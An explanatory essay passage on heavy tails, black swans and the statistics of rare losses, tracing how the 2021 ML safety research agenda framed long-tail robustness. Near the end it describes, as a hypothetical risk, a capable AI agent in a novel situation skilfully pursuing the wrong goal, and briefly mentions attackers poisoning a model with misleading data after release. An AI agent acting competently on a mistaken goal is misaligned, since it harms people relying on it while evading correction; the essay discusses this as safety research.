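# Black swans and heavy-tailed risk as a reason to make machine learning robust to rare events

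## What are heavy tails, black swans and long-tail robustness?

Long-tail robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working when inputs or events are rare, unusual or extreme. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, treat it as a priority because they think a few extreme events may account for much of the harm AI systems can do. They therefore argue that developers should test a model against such events before relying on it. These researchers borrow from statistics the idea of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme values can outweigh all the ordinary ones. They also use the term "black swan" from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, for an event of great consequence that catches people by surprise.

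### Thin and heavy tails

A distribution describes how common each possible value of a quantity is. In a plot of adult heights, most people fall in a hump around the average. The low stretches at either end, for very short and very tall people, are the tails. Height has thin tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Many people are thousands of times as rich as others, so the distribution of wealth has a heavy tail.

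Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. But if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has about $35,999,000 and the other about $1,000.

The height case follows from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. The chance that a value lies more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135, so the chance of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single value more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. Two values beyond three standard deviations are therefore about 1,800 times more likely than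 one beyond six. With a heavy tail, the single extreme value is the more likely of the two, and a huge total almost always comes from one huge value.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few of them can dominate the total. When the tail follows a power law, the tail exponent measures how heavy it is, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gives two contrasting examples in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The most successful 1% of musical artists earn around 77% of all artists' revenue, while the tallest 10% of a group of people have not much more than 10% of the group's total height.

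Large deviations are still rare under heavy tails, although people often assume otherwise. Under a bell curve, 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb puts that share at between 75 and 95% when tails are as heavy as those in financial markets. Most days in these markets are therefore quieter than a bell curve would suggest, but the rare bad days are far worse.

Some harms have heavy tails, like wealth, and others have thin tails, like height. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a companion page to the AI Safety Book textbook, illustrates the difference with forest fires and shark attacks. A shark can seldom attack many people at once, so the death toll builds up from many small incidents. A fire spreads from tree to tree, so the few largest fires may destroy more forest than all the rest. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) makes the same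 distinction between infectious diseases and falls from ladders. It is reasonable to suspect a heavy tail when one failure can set off the next, though only data on the losses can confirm it.

Writers describe tails as heavy, fat, thick or long, but they don't use these terms consistently. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) follows a mathematical usage in which every fat-tailed distribution is long-tailed and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed, but not the reverse. Hendrycks uses "long-tailed" as the opposite of "thin-tailed". Taleb avoids both "heavy" and "long" because he finds them ambiguous. "Heavy-tailed" is the broadest of the mathematical terms and the safest for general use.

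### Tail events and black swans

A tail event is a rare event with a very large effect, whether or not anyone foresaw that kind of event. The effect need not be bad. Hendrycks lists the Internet and ChatGPT alongside the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. A severe earthquake in California would also be a tail event, even though people there expect one and just don't know when it will come.

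A black swan is a tail event of a kind people did not foresee. The name comes from a European belief that all swans were white, which held until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. Taleb made the phrase a term for risk in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In its prologue, he gives such an event three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And people concoct explanations for it afterwards that make it seem predictable.

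Definitions of a black swan differ on who has to be surprised. Hendrycks mentions a strict definition, under which the event is unknown to everybody and impossible to anticipate. Very few events meet it. He instead uses what he calls a looser, more practical definition: a highly impactful event that most people largely did not expect. This covers many events, including some that specialists had been warning about for years.

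Taleb's own view differs from both, because he thinks whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, he calls the search for an "objective Black Swan", the same for everyone, the most severe mistake that readers make about his idea. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the planners. His other standard example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until its slaughter, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. In engineering, whether a hazard is a black swan would then depend on what the builders know. A hazard that every traffic policeman knows about could still be a black swan for the team that built a driving system, if nobody on the team had thought of it.

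A heavy tail is a fact about the sizes of events, whereas a black swan depends on what somebody failed to expect. Taleb writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that black swans are "not about fat tails", which only make them worse by increasing the damage. He calls an event a grey swan if it is rare and consequential but still consistent with a known statistical pattern. Someone who assumes a bell curve will take the same event for a black swan.

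### Known and unknown unknowns

Hendrycks sorts events by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them, and illustrates the resulting categories with the example of a student preparing for an exam.

| Category | Aware of it? | Understand it? | The student's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | A regular type of question that the student can answer |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | A topic the student never revised but turns out to know |
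| Known unknown | Yes | Not fully | A regular type of question that the student cannot reliably answer |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | A hard question on a topic the student has never met |

The last two rows matter most for risk. A known unknown is a kind of event that people know exists but do not fully understand or cannot time, such as the Californian earthquake. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) complain that readers of *The Black Swan* overlook events that have stable, well-known properties but still do not lend themselves to prediction. An unknown unknown is a kind of event that nobody concerned has thought of, so nobody has specifically prepared for it.

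Hendrycks describes black swans as the tail events among the unknown unknowns. Kay (2020) likewise writes in *Coronavirus* that Taleb's metaphor describes the unknown unknowns of business and finance. This description fits the strict definition well but the loose one poorly, because Hendrycks also counts the 2008 crisis as a black swan while granting that some people in finance predicted it. His description covers that crisis only if "unknown" means "unknown to most people".

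### Did anyone foresee 2008 and COVID-19?

The financial crisis and the pandemic are the textbook's main modern examples, and Taleb has denied that either was a black swan.

Hendrycks argues that before the 2008 crash many people, including many who worked in finance, assumed that house prices would always rise, and that most financial experts did not see the crash coming. In *The Black Swan: Quotes & Warnings*, on his website, Taleb insists that a banking crisis had to come sooner or later and was "NOT A BLACK SWAN", and he compares the banks to a plane whose pilot is drunk and cannot fly. He backs this with passages written before the crash, so it is more than hindsight. They come from his 2007 book, and he dates them to 2003–2006. One describes the mortgage institution Fannie Mae as sitting on a barrel of dynamite. Another warns that banks had merged into a few large, interrelated firms,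 so that failures would be fewer but "when one fails, they all fall".

Taleb has not always used the term the same way, however. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (2010), he traces the crisis to five forces, all tied to people misunderstanding and hiding the risks of "consequential low probability events (Black Swans)". This fits the observer-relative definition if the crash was a black swan for bankers who trusted their risk models but not for Taleb. Still, his paper gives readers a precedent for calling the 2008 crisis a black swan.

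Taleb was just as firm that the Covid-19 pandemic was not a black swan. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020), he called it "a white swan" and said companies had no excuse for being unprepared. He also complained in the New Yorker article *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan* (2020) that his term had become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". Yet the prologue to his book lists epidemics, along with fads and fashions, among the things that follow "Black Swan dynamics".

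*The black swan paradox*, an academic critique, argues that calling the pandemic "wholly predictable" after it arrived looks rather like Taleb's third attribute, the explanation people concoct afterwards. It also points out that nobody has settled whether the "event" is the outbreak or its worldwide consequences, and suggests that the label may depend more on subjectivity than on evidence. The hindsight charge seems unfair, since epidemiologists had warned several governments for years, as Hendrycks himself notes. The ambiguity about the event is harder to answer, because someone could easily have expected a pandemic without expecting what followed from it.

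Both events were black swans on the loose definition but not on the strict one, because people had warned of both. They show how much damage a known kind of event can do when most people have not prepared for it, so they are not evidence about the danger of events that nobody could imagine.

### The machine learning terms

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from training data, the examples its developers give it. The distribution of that data is how common or rare each kind of example is. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. If developers train a road-sign reader on summer photographs from one city and drivers then use it in another city in the snow, the distribution has shifted. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything expected from the training distribution, such as a chest X-ray given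 to the sign reader.

A rare input is one that a model seldom receives, regardless of how much harm an error would cause. It can still be in-distribution, since a large enough collection of road photographs will contain a few very odd signs. Distribution shift can occur through a change in the mix of ordinary inputs alone.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. An ordinary benchmark may closely resemble the training data. A robustness benchmark changes the conditions, for instance by blurring images, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A stress test goes further and puts a system under unusual or extreme conditions to find out where it fails.

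Taleb also recommends robustness, but he means the ability to survive a shock that nobody predicted. His examples in *Beware those Black Swans* (2010) are the second kidney and the bank with high cash reserves. The opposite is fragility, where harm grows faster than the size of the shock. For example, a bridge is fragile if it can carry ten one-tonne cars in turn but collapses under one ten-tonne lorry. Taleb holds that people can detect and even measure fragility, although they cannot know the statistics of the shocks themselves. A robustness benchmark tests a model's answers, so a high score is little evidence that the people who depend on the model could withstand a wrong one.

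### Two meanings of "long tail"

In machine learning, "the long tail" usually refers to the many kinds of input that are each rare. For example, most stop signs that a self-driving car passes are upright and clean, but a few are bent from a collision, covered in stickers or partly hidden by a branch. The tail is long because the list of such oddities has no obvious end. Although each one is rare, a car that drives far enough will keep meeting some of them.

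In risk analysis, the long tail is the large, rare losses in a heavy-tailed distribution of losses. The stock market moves only a little on most days, but once in a long while it crashes, and that one day can cost investors more than years of ordinary bad days. An investor could care a great deal about these large losses without caring how many kinds of crash there are.

The literature often conflates extreme values with rare cases. Hendrycks's examples of long-tailed distributions include earthquake magnitude and word frequency. The extreme values of earthquake magnitude are the disasters, but the extreme values of word frequency belong to words like "the" and "I", which are common in any language model's training data. The words likely to give a model trouble are the many rare ones, at the low end of the same distribution.

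A long tail of rare inputs does not imply a heavy tail of losses, or vice versa. A car that misreads a tilted stop sign at an empty junction has failed on a rare input without causing harm, and even a serious collision there would have a limited number of victims. A trading program that has borrowed heavily can lose a fortune on familiar inputs if many other programs sell at the same moment, and better handling of unusual inputs would not prevent that loss.

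A 2021 research agenda made black swans a topic for machine learning safety. To argue that long-tail robustness protects against catastrophe, its supporters have to show that failures on rare inputs produce a good share of the largest losses. That could be true if the situations a model seldom sees are also the ones where mistakes do the most harm, or if one failure can spread to other systems. Both are empirical claims about particular systems, and neither follows from the shape of the input distribution.

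## Why do averages mislead when losses are heavy-tailed?

People usually measure a risk by its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Over enough trials, the average loss per trial should approach this figure, so people estimate it by averaging the losses on record. When losses are heavy-tailed, even a long record can contain none of the events that make up much of the expected loss. The average is then too low, and people can't detect the error from the record alone.

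Hendrycks illustrates this with a set of small losses that have an average of about 4 and a median, or middle value, of 3. Adding a single loss of 10,000 raises the average to about 14 but leaves the median at 3. An average calculated just before that loss would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model with a power-law tail is the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth in the late 19th century. If the smallest possible loss counts as 1, the chance that a loss X exceeds a given size x is

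P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of 1 or more,

where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. With α = 1, doubling the size of a loss halves the chance of exceeding it. With α = 2, doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter. The factor is the same however large the loss already is. Under a bell curve, by contrast, each further doubling cuts the chance far more sharply than the one before.

To find the mean, multiply each loss x by its probability density, αx^(−α−1), and integrate from 1 to infinity. The result is

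mean = α / (α − 1), for α above 1.

The mean is 1.5 at α = 3 and 11 at α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Each loss is still finite, but large losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size, so the average tends to keep climbing as more losses are recorded and never settles. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. For α between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the textbook margins of error for estimating it do not apply because they assume a finite variance.

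Researchers have reported tail exponents above and below these thresholds. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) gives values of about 3 for daily moves in the Dow Jones share index, 1.5 for the revenue of top films, 0.7 for the number of victims in identity thefts and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. Taken at face value, the last two exponents imply distributions with no finite mean.

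### How much of the loss comes from rare events

Suppose a tester runs N trials, each with a loss drawn from a Pareto distribution. Calculating the share of the expected loss that comes from events rarer than 1 in N takes three steps.

1. Find the loss t that a trial exceeds with probability 1/N. Since t^(−α) = 1/N, t = N^(1/α).
2. Integrate as before, but from t instead of 1. Losses above t contribute t^(1−α) × α/(α − 1) to the mean.
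3. Divide by the whole mean, α/(α − 1). This leaves t^(1−α), which equals N^−(1 − 1/α).

The 80/20 rule is the same formula with N = 5 and a tail exponent of about 1.14, where the largest fifth of the losses make up a little over 80% of the total. The results for N = 10,000 are as follows.

| Tail exponent α | Mean loss | Size of a 1-in-10,000 loss | Share of expected loss from rarer events |
|---|---|---|---|
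| 3 | 1.5 | 22 | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 464 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 2,154 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4,329 | 43% |

At α = 1.1, the worst one-in-10,000 events account for 43% of the expected loss, yet there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 trials include none of them. A clean run of 10,000 trials is good evidence of a low expected loss if α is 3, but weak evidence if α is 1.1. Running more trials helps only slowly at α = 1.1, because events expected less than once in a million trials still account for 28% of the expected loss.

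### Why accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, so it counts all errors equally. Suppose Model A errs once in 100 cases, and each error causes a loss of 1. Model B errs once in 200 cases, and most of its errors also cause a loss of 1, but one in 1,000 of its errors causes a loss of a million. Model B is more accurate, at 99.5% against 99%, but its expected loss is about 5.0 per case, about 500 times Model A's 0.01.

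Weighting each error by the loss it causes corrects the score only for errors that turn up in the test. Model B makes its error with a loss of one million once in 200,000 cases, so a test of 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of catching one. In the other 95% of tests, Model B makes around 50 minor errors and Model A makes around 100, so the tester would prefer Model B even after weighting every error correctly.

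### Small errors in small probabilities

If the costly event has never happened in testing, someone has to estimate its probability, and a small mistake can reverse the decision. Hendrycks gives the example of a lottery that pays $15 in 99.9% of plays and costs the player $10,000 in the other 0.1%. Its expected value is 0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about +$4.99, so it looks worth playing. If the chance of losing is actually 0.3%, the expected value is −$15.05.

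A player breaks even when the chance of losing is about 0.15%, but experience is a poor guide to whether the real chance is higher or lower. Someone who played 300 times would have a 74% chance of winning every time in the good version of the lottery and a 41% chance in the bad one. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) suggests that estimating the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes perhaps 3,000 days of data, and that a once-in-5,000-days event takes 15,000 days or more. People rarely have that much data, so they rely on a theory about how the world works, and Taleb writes that they need more theory the rarer the event is.

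Hendrycks concludes that this kind of cost-benefit analysis makes sense only if the probabilities are known to be accurate. That seems too strong, even for his own lottery. A player with good reason to believe the chance of losing is below 0.05%, or above 1%, can decide without knowing the exact figure. The analysis fails when the range of plausible probabilities includes the break-even point, and it is even less reliable when the size of the loss is also uncertain.

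### Taleb's fourth quadrant

Taleb sorts decisions by whether the tails are thin or heavy and whether the payoff is simple or complex. A simple payoff depends only on whether an event happens, while a complex payoff also depends on how large the event is.

| | Simple payoff (yes or no) | Complex payoff (size matters) |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe: many laboratory experiments | Mostly safe: standard statistics work well |
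| Heavy tails | Safe: extreme sizes do not affect the payoff | The fourth quadrant: estimates are unreliable |

*Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) contrasts wine ratings with credit ratings to illustrate simple and complex payoffs. A wrong wine rating does the buyer very little harm, whereas wrong credit ratings bankrupted banks. Taleb adds that a forecaster can be "right 99% of the time" and still fail, because the remaining 1% can outweigh everything else. Accuracy has the same weakness, since it scores each answer only as right or wrong, while the people who rely on the model face complex payoffs. If the losses from AI systems are heavy-tailed, which is a separate empirical question, decisions about deploying them fall in the fourth quadrant, where payoffs are complex and tails are heavy.

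Large events in this quadrant also have no typical size. With thin tails, a value that passes a high threshold usually passes it only narrowly. Taleb gives the example of human lifespan, in which a woman of 79 can expect to live about 10 more years, but a woman of 90 only about 4.7. With a Pareto distribution, losses above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. At α = 1.5, losses over $1 million average $3 million, and losses over $1 billion average $3 billion.

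Real markets look more like the second case. Taleb examined price changes in 43 economic variables, including currencies, share indices and commodities. Upward moves more than 10 times the average size were on average 13.9 times that size. Those more than 20 times the average size were on average 35.9 times as large as the average move, although there were only six of them. A bank can therefore correctly calculate a 99% chance of losing no more than $1 million and still not know whether it would lose $2 million or $100 million in the remaining 1% of cases.

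Taleb distrusts stress tests for this reason, since their designers have to choose how severe the crisis will be. His criticism is strong against tests meant to certify that a bank would survive a crisis, but weaker against tests meant to find faults, because a fault that shows up under a moderate shock is worth fixing even if the real shock turns out to be ten times larger.

### How slowly the average settles

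The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean if that mean is finite, but it doesn't guarantee how fast. In *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), Taleb calculates how many observations from a heavy-tailed distribution give as reliable an average as 30 from a bell curve. The answer is 543 for a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and more than a billion for the 80/20 distribution, where α is about 1.14.

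The sample average also usually underestimates the true mean, because most samples contain too few of the largest losses. In the occasional sample that includes a huge loss, the average is far above the true mean. A company that judges its risk by its own uneventful history will therefore usually be too optimistic.

Measures of how heavy the tail is have a similar problem. One standard measure, kurtosis, depends on the fourth power of each deviation from the average, so large deviations dominate it. Taleb found that a single day accounted for 79% of the kurtosis of the S&P 500 share index over 56 years, and 94% of the kurtosis of silver over 46 years. In 10,000 observations from a bell curve, the largest would account for about 0.6%. Each market's estimate therefore depended mostly on whether the record included one particular day.

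Estimating the tail exponent α directly is not much more reliable. Taleb estimated it more than 40,000 times from different samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1, which is the difference between α = 2 and α = 3. A smaller change in the exponent can multiply the expected losses beyond a high threshold by more than ten.

Other statisticians are more hopeful. In *Taming Black Swans*, Downey (2023) argues that statistical tools can identify long-tailed distributions, estimate their parameters and improve predictions about rare events such as earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes. This is compatible with much of what Taleb says. A heavy-tailed model will usually predict extremes better than a bell curve, even if its estimates are too rough to base a large bet on.

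### Are the power laws real?

The calculations above assume a power law, and the evidence for power laws is often weak. Researchers have traditionally looked for one by plotting how common events of each size are on logarithmic axes and checking for a straight line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) shows that other distributions can also look roughly straight on such a plot, especially in small samples.

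They propose a stricter test. First they fit the best power law to the data and measure how far the data stray from it. Then they generate many artificial data sets from that power law and count how many stray at least as far from their own best fit. If 10% or fewer do, they reject the power law. Finally, they check whether another distribution fits better.

They applied this to 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the test, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but in most cases other distributions fitted about as well. The power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, was the hardest alternative to rule out, and they could do so only for the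 sizes of web downloads.

Exponents vary between studies too. Sornette puts the tail exponent for forest fires at 0.3 to 0.5, which would make the average fire size infinite. Clauset and colleagues' best fit to a different set of fires is equivalent to about 1.2 on the same scale, which would make the average finite. Such a gap can also come from how researchers fit the exponents. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares Clauset and colleagues' results with an earlier set by Newman. The exponents for the eleven phenomena in both sets should match but do not, partly because the two studies chose different fitting ranges and methods.

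Averages can mislead even if losses don't follow a power law, because a log-normal distribution can also have a heavy tail. In a very spread-out log-normal, where each standard deviation multiplies the loss by about 20, events rarer than 1 in 10,000 account for 24% of the expected loss, close to the 22% for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. But events rarer than one in a billion account for about 3% of the expected loss under the Pareto distribution and only 0.1% under the log-normal.

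The warning about a clean run of 10,000 trials can therefore hold without a true power law, but claims about infinite means and once-in-a-billion catastrophes need one. Taleb says that if the distribution were not a power law, his argument would take longer to phrase but would not change. That is a fair defence of caution, but it doesn't justify using a fitted exponent to calculate the size of a disaster nobody has seen.

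### Losses have limits

Real losses can't grow without limit. A fire can't burn more forest than there is, and an insurer usually limits what it will pay on a policy. The data show signs of such limits. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cut-off, beyond which large values become rare much faster, fitted almost a dozen of their 24 data sets clearly better than a pure power law did.

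Any upper limit on losses makes the mean and variance finite, but a high limit helps less than a low one. In the Pareto example with α = 1.1, events rarer than 1 in 10,000 account for 43% of the expected loss when there is no limit. Their share falls to about 27% if no loss can exceed a million times the smallest one, and to 11% if the limit is 10,000 times the smallest loss.

When α is below 1, the limit on losses largely determines the average. At α = 0.5, raising the limit fourfold roughly doubles the expected loss, so anyone estimating the average needs to know the worst possible loss quite precisely. Taleb points out that even an insurer that caps every claim can face so many at once that its total loss is practically unlimited.

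Taleb nevertheless recommends capping losses as a way out of the fourth quadrant, because someone with a fixed maximum loss does not need to know how bad the event could be. This works when somebody has set the limit and can enforce it. A natural limit, such as the number of people alive, may be far too high to be reassuring.

### Dragon-kings

Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon-kings, can be predicted. They are even larger than the power law for smaller events would suggest, because some mechanism has amplified them. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would imply, which he attributes to centuries of centralised government. By contrast, if one power law describes events of all sizes, a great earthquake is a small one that kept growing, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings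 as a "frontal refutal" of the claim that black swans characterise most systems.

Sornette's main financial evidence concerns drawdowns, or runs of consecutive losses. Suppose a market falls by 10% on three days in a row. A one-day fall of that size happens about once in 1,000 trading days, or once in four years. If the three falls were independent, the run would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in 4 million years. Yet markets have had many crashes that large within a few decades, so the falls can't be independent. He reports that a single distribution fits about 99% of drawdowns in the Nasdaq index, and that statistical tests reject the hypothesis that the few largest belong to it.

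If Sornette is right, averages are even more misleading than a power law implies, because the worst losses are larger than even a heavy tail fitted to the ordinary losses would predict. But it may be possible to predict some of them. He looks for signs of the amplifying mechanism, such as prices that rise faster and faster as investors copy one another. He reports that the European aerospace industry routinely uses a similar method to check composite structures, by listening to the sounds they emit under increasing stress.

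The approach is more convincing for materials than for markets, because engineers can load many similar tanks until they break. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group issued advance warnings of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Those successes are hard to judge without a count of the false alarms. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a submission to the US Congress, Taleb says that predicting financial risks "has only worked on computers so far". He had also found that large losses in one year did not predict large losses in the next, but this does not refute Sornette, who predicts crashes from accelerating growth, not from earlier crashes.

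Researchers disagree about whether dragon-kings exist in some systems. Some seismologists find unusually many large earthquakes along particular faults, while others say the excess disappears when they analyse the whole region. Where dragon-kings do exist, forecasters need to know the mechanism that causes them and have a way to monitor it, and they can't get either from a record of past losses.

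## How did black swans become a reason to study robustness in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers were studying how models behave on unfamiliar data well before the 2021 research agenda that linked the problem to black swans. In the earlier work, they studied how a system could detect inputs it was not equipped to handle. The agenda added the claim that the largest losses come from unfamiliar situations.

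### Forerunners

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists ways AI systems could cause accidents, has a section on robustness to distributional change. It compares models to people flying an aeroplane or looking after children for the first time. These people will make mistakes, and the skill they most need is to recognise their own ignorance instead of trusting habits they formed elsewhere. Models often lack this skill. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. A cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of damage with them in an office.

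One assumption, called covariate shift, makes the problem easier for prediction tasks. If x is the input and y is the correct output, the assumption is that

p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x),

where p₀ is the training distribution and p* is the distribution the model meets later. The mix of inputs may change, but any given input still calls for the same output. This is reasonable for speech, since a word is still the same word in a noisy room. It fails for a model of house prices trained before the 2008 crash, because the same house sold for less afterwards. Many black swans are of the second kind, in which something that people took to be fixed turns out not to be.

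*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as aspects that the system's models do not capture. Dietterich argues that AI must be robust to both if people are going to let it drive cars, manage the power grid, trade shares and control weapons.

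As Dietterich defines them, unknown unknowns are unknown to the system but not necessarily to people. A stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down could be an unknown unknown for a driving system even if the system's engineers have often seen one. Testers could therefore list many of these unknown unknowns in advance, but they could not list a strict black swan.

In a 2024 lecture, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich summarised the methods from his address. They include optimisation that allows for errors in the system's model, objectives that account for risk as well as the average result, and anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training. These methods aim to make a system cautious, whereas the 2021 agenda put more weight on testing systems against extreme events.

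### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving models the right objectives) and systemic safety (addressing the wider setting in which people use models). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this as a broader view of safety than that of the 2016 paper, which concentrated on alignment and robustness.

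The agenda's robustness chapter has one part on adversaries, who set out to trick a model, and another called "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". The second part starts with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems wiped a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. Its next example is stop signs, which may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights. A car should also ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt, painted on the side of a bus or attached to an open gate. The agenda adds that even models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data were not robust to unusual road scenes.

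Unusual stop signs are part of a long tail of rare inputs, while the Flash Crash is part of a heavy tail of losses. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the two by calling rare road events "extremely impactful", but the examples belong together only if an unusual input can set off a chain of failures, which is plausible in a market but much less plausible at a road junction.

### Why human-level robustness might not be enough

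The agenda argues that models need to be more robust than people, since even groups of people had great difficulty coping with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. It also predicts that future AI systems will work in larger, more connected environments with more feedback loops, which would produce more extreme events than those seen today.

This standard is much higher than the stop signs require. Most people can tell that a sign on a shirt is not an instruction to stop, so human-level performance would solve that problem. Before the crises of 2008 and 2020, specialists had given warnings, but institutions had not prepared. A model that interpreted strange inputs better than any person would have helped only if those institutions had acted on its answers.

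A better reason to ask for more than human-level robustness is that copies of a model share its mistakes. If 1,000 drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading a new kind of sign, about one of them will misread it, but 1,000 cars running the same model could all misread it on the same day. Even a model that makes fewer mistakes than the average driver could therefore cause a larger disaster.

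The agenda also argues that developers have some incentive to make systems robust but little incentive to prepare for events outside past experience, "even though Black Swan events are inevitable". This seems broadly right. Customers notice frequent failures, while a company that guards against a once-in-a-century event pays for that protection every year and will probably never see a benefit.

The paper's main evidence about competition is the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the paper, Boeing made unsafe design choices and put pressure on inspectors to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes within five months then killed 346 people. This is good evidence that competition can lead companies to take shortcuts, but Boeing neglected ordinary safety work rather than failing to imagine a new kind of event.

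### What the agenda asks researchers to build

The first proposal is for harsher benchmarks. Researchers would expose systems to new, unusual and extreme distribution shifts, including some that are hard even for people, until the systems failed. Simulated data could reproduce the structure of real long-tail events, as it already did in some companies' tests. Researchers would prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but choosing tests by how far accuracy falls will favour inputs that are difficult for models, which may not be the inputs where mistakes cause serious harm.

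Beyond image classification, the authors want researchers to study "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully does the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. They also suggest interactive environments where random shocks of different kinds permanently change what happens afterwards, and environments where a system's outputs alter its surroundings and create feedback loops. A simulation like this could reproduce something like the Flash Crash, which a set of photographs could not, but its designers would still have to invent the shocks.

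Such tests would also provide training data. The authors expect a system to become more robust as it encounters more unusual situations, so they recommend collecting highly unusual data, altering existing examples to make new ones, and simulating inputs that would be difficult or impossible to find in nature.

Adaptation is the one proposal that doesn't depend on somebody imagining the event in advance. The agenda calls for models that learn quickly from new experiences after release. This could help with changes that unfold over weeks, but it is little use if the first encounter is the disaster. It also lets an attacker harm the model by feeding it misleading data after release, so the agenda includes research on defences.

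Finally, the authors suggest that studying adversaries might help prevent accidents. An adversary searches for a model's weakest point, so a model that withstands these attacks may also withstand accidents. But researchers at the time mostly studied adversaries who could make only tiny changes to an input. Learning to withstand slight changes to a photograph does little to prepare a model for a new kind of event, and the authors urge researchers to study broader attacks.

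### The catastrophic-risk rationale

Hendrycks gave a more alarming rationale in comments for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research. He said that he and his co-authors had written the agenda for machine learning researchers in general, and wanted more than a third of them to work on safety. To avoid putting these readers off, they left out terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only implied or hinted at existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

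He argued that black swans matter because it is hard to be safe without high reliability, which AI may still lack when it is superhuman in important respects. His example was MNIST, a beginners' dataset of handwritten digits. Models had solved it for typical inputs, but he said no classifier was yet reliable on atypical ones. If researchers could not achieve reliability on digits, they had little reason to assume it would come automatically on harder tasks.

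The MNIST example shows that a model can perform well on typical inputs and badly on strange ones. It doesn't show how much harm such failures can cause, since a misread digit is usually a small problem. Hendrycks's case for catastrophe also depends on his suggestion that an agent pursuing a goal might become unreliable in a novel or extreme situation and "start heavily optimizing the wrong thing". If the agent were powerful enough, this accidental failure could threaten humanity.

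This is the same competent error on a much larger scale. A confused image classifier gives a wrong answer, but a confused agent could keep acting skilfully on its mistake. This extension from classifiers to agents is plausible, but it depends on the agent remaining capable while pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that stopped working in a strange situation would be far less dangerous. The agenda's stop-sign examples test recognition, so they cannot distinguish between these two failures.

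Hendrycks restated the agenda in terms of existential risk in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and a co-author still define robustness as coping with "abnormal, unforeseen, unusual, highly impactful, or adversarial events", but the only research area they list under it is adversarial robustness. They now put unknown unknowns and unexpected rare events under anomaly detection, which is a form of monitoring.

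The post uses a formula that helps explain the division:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

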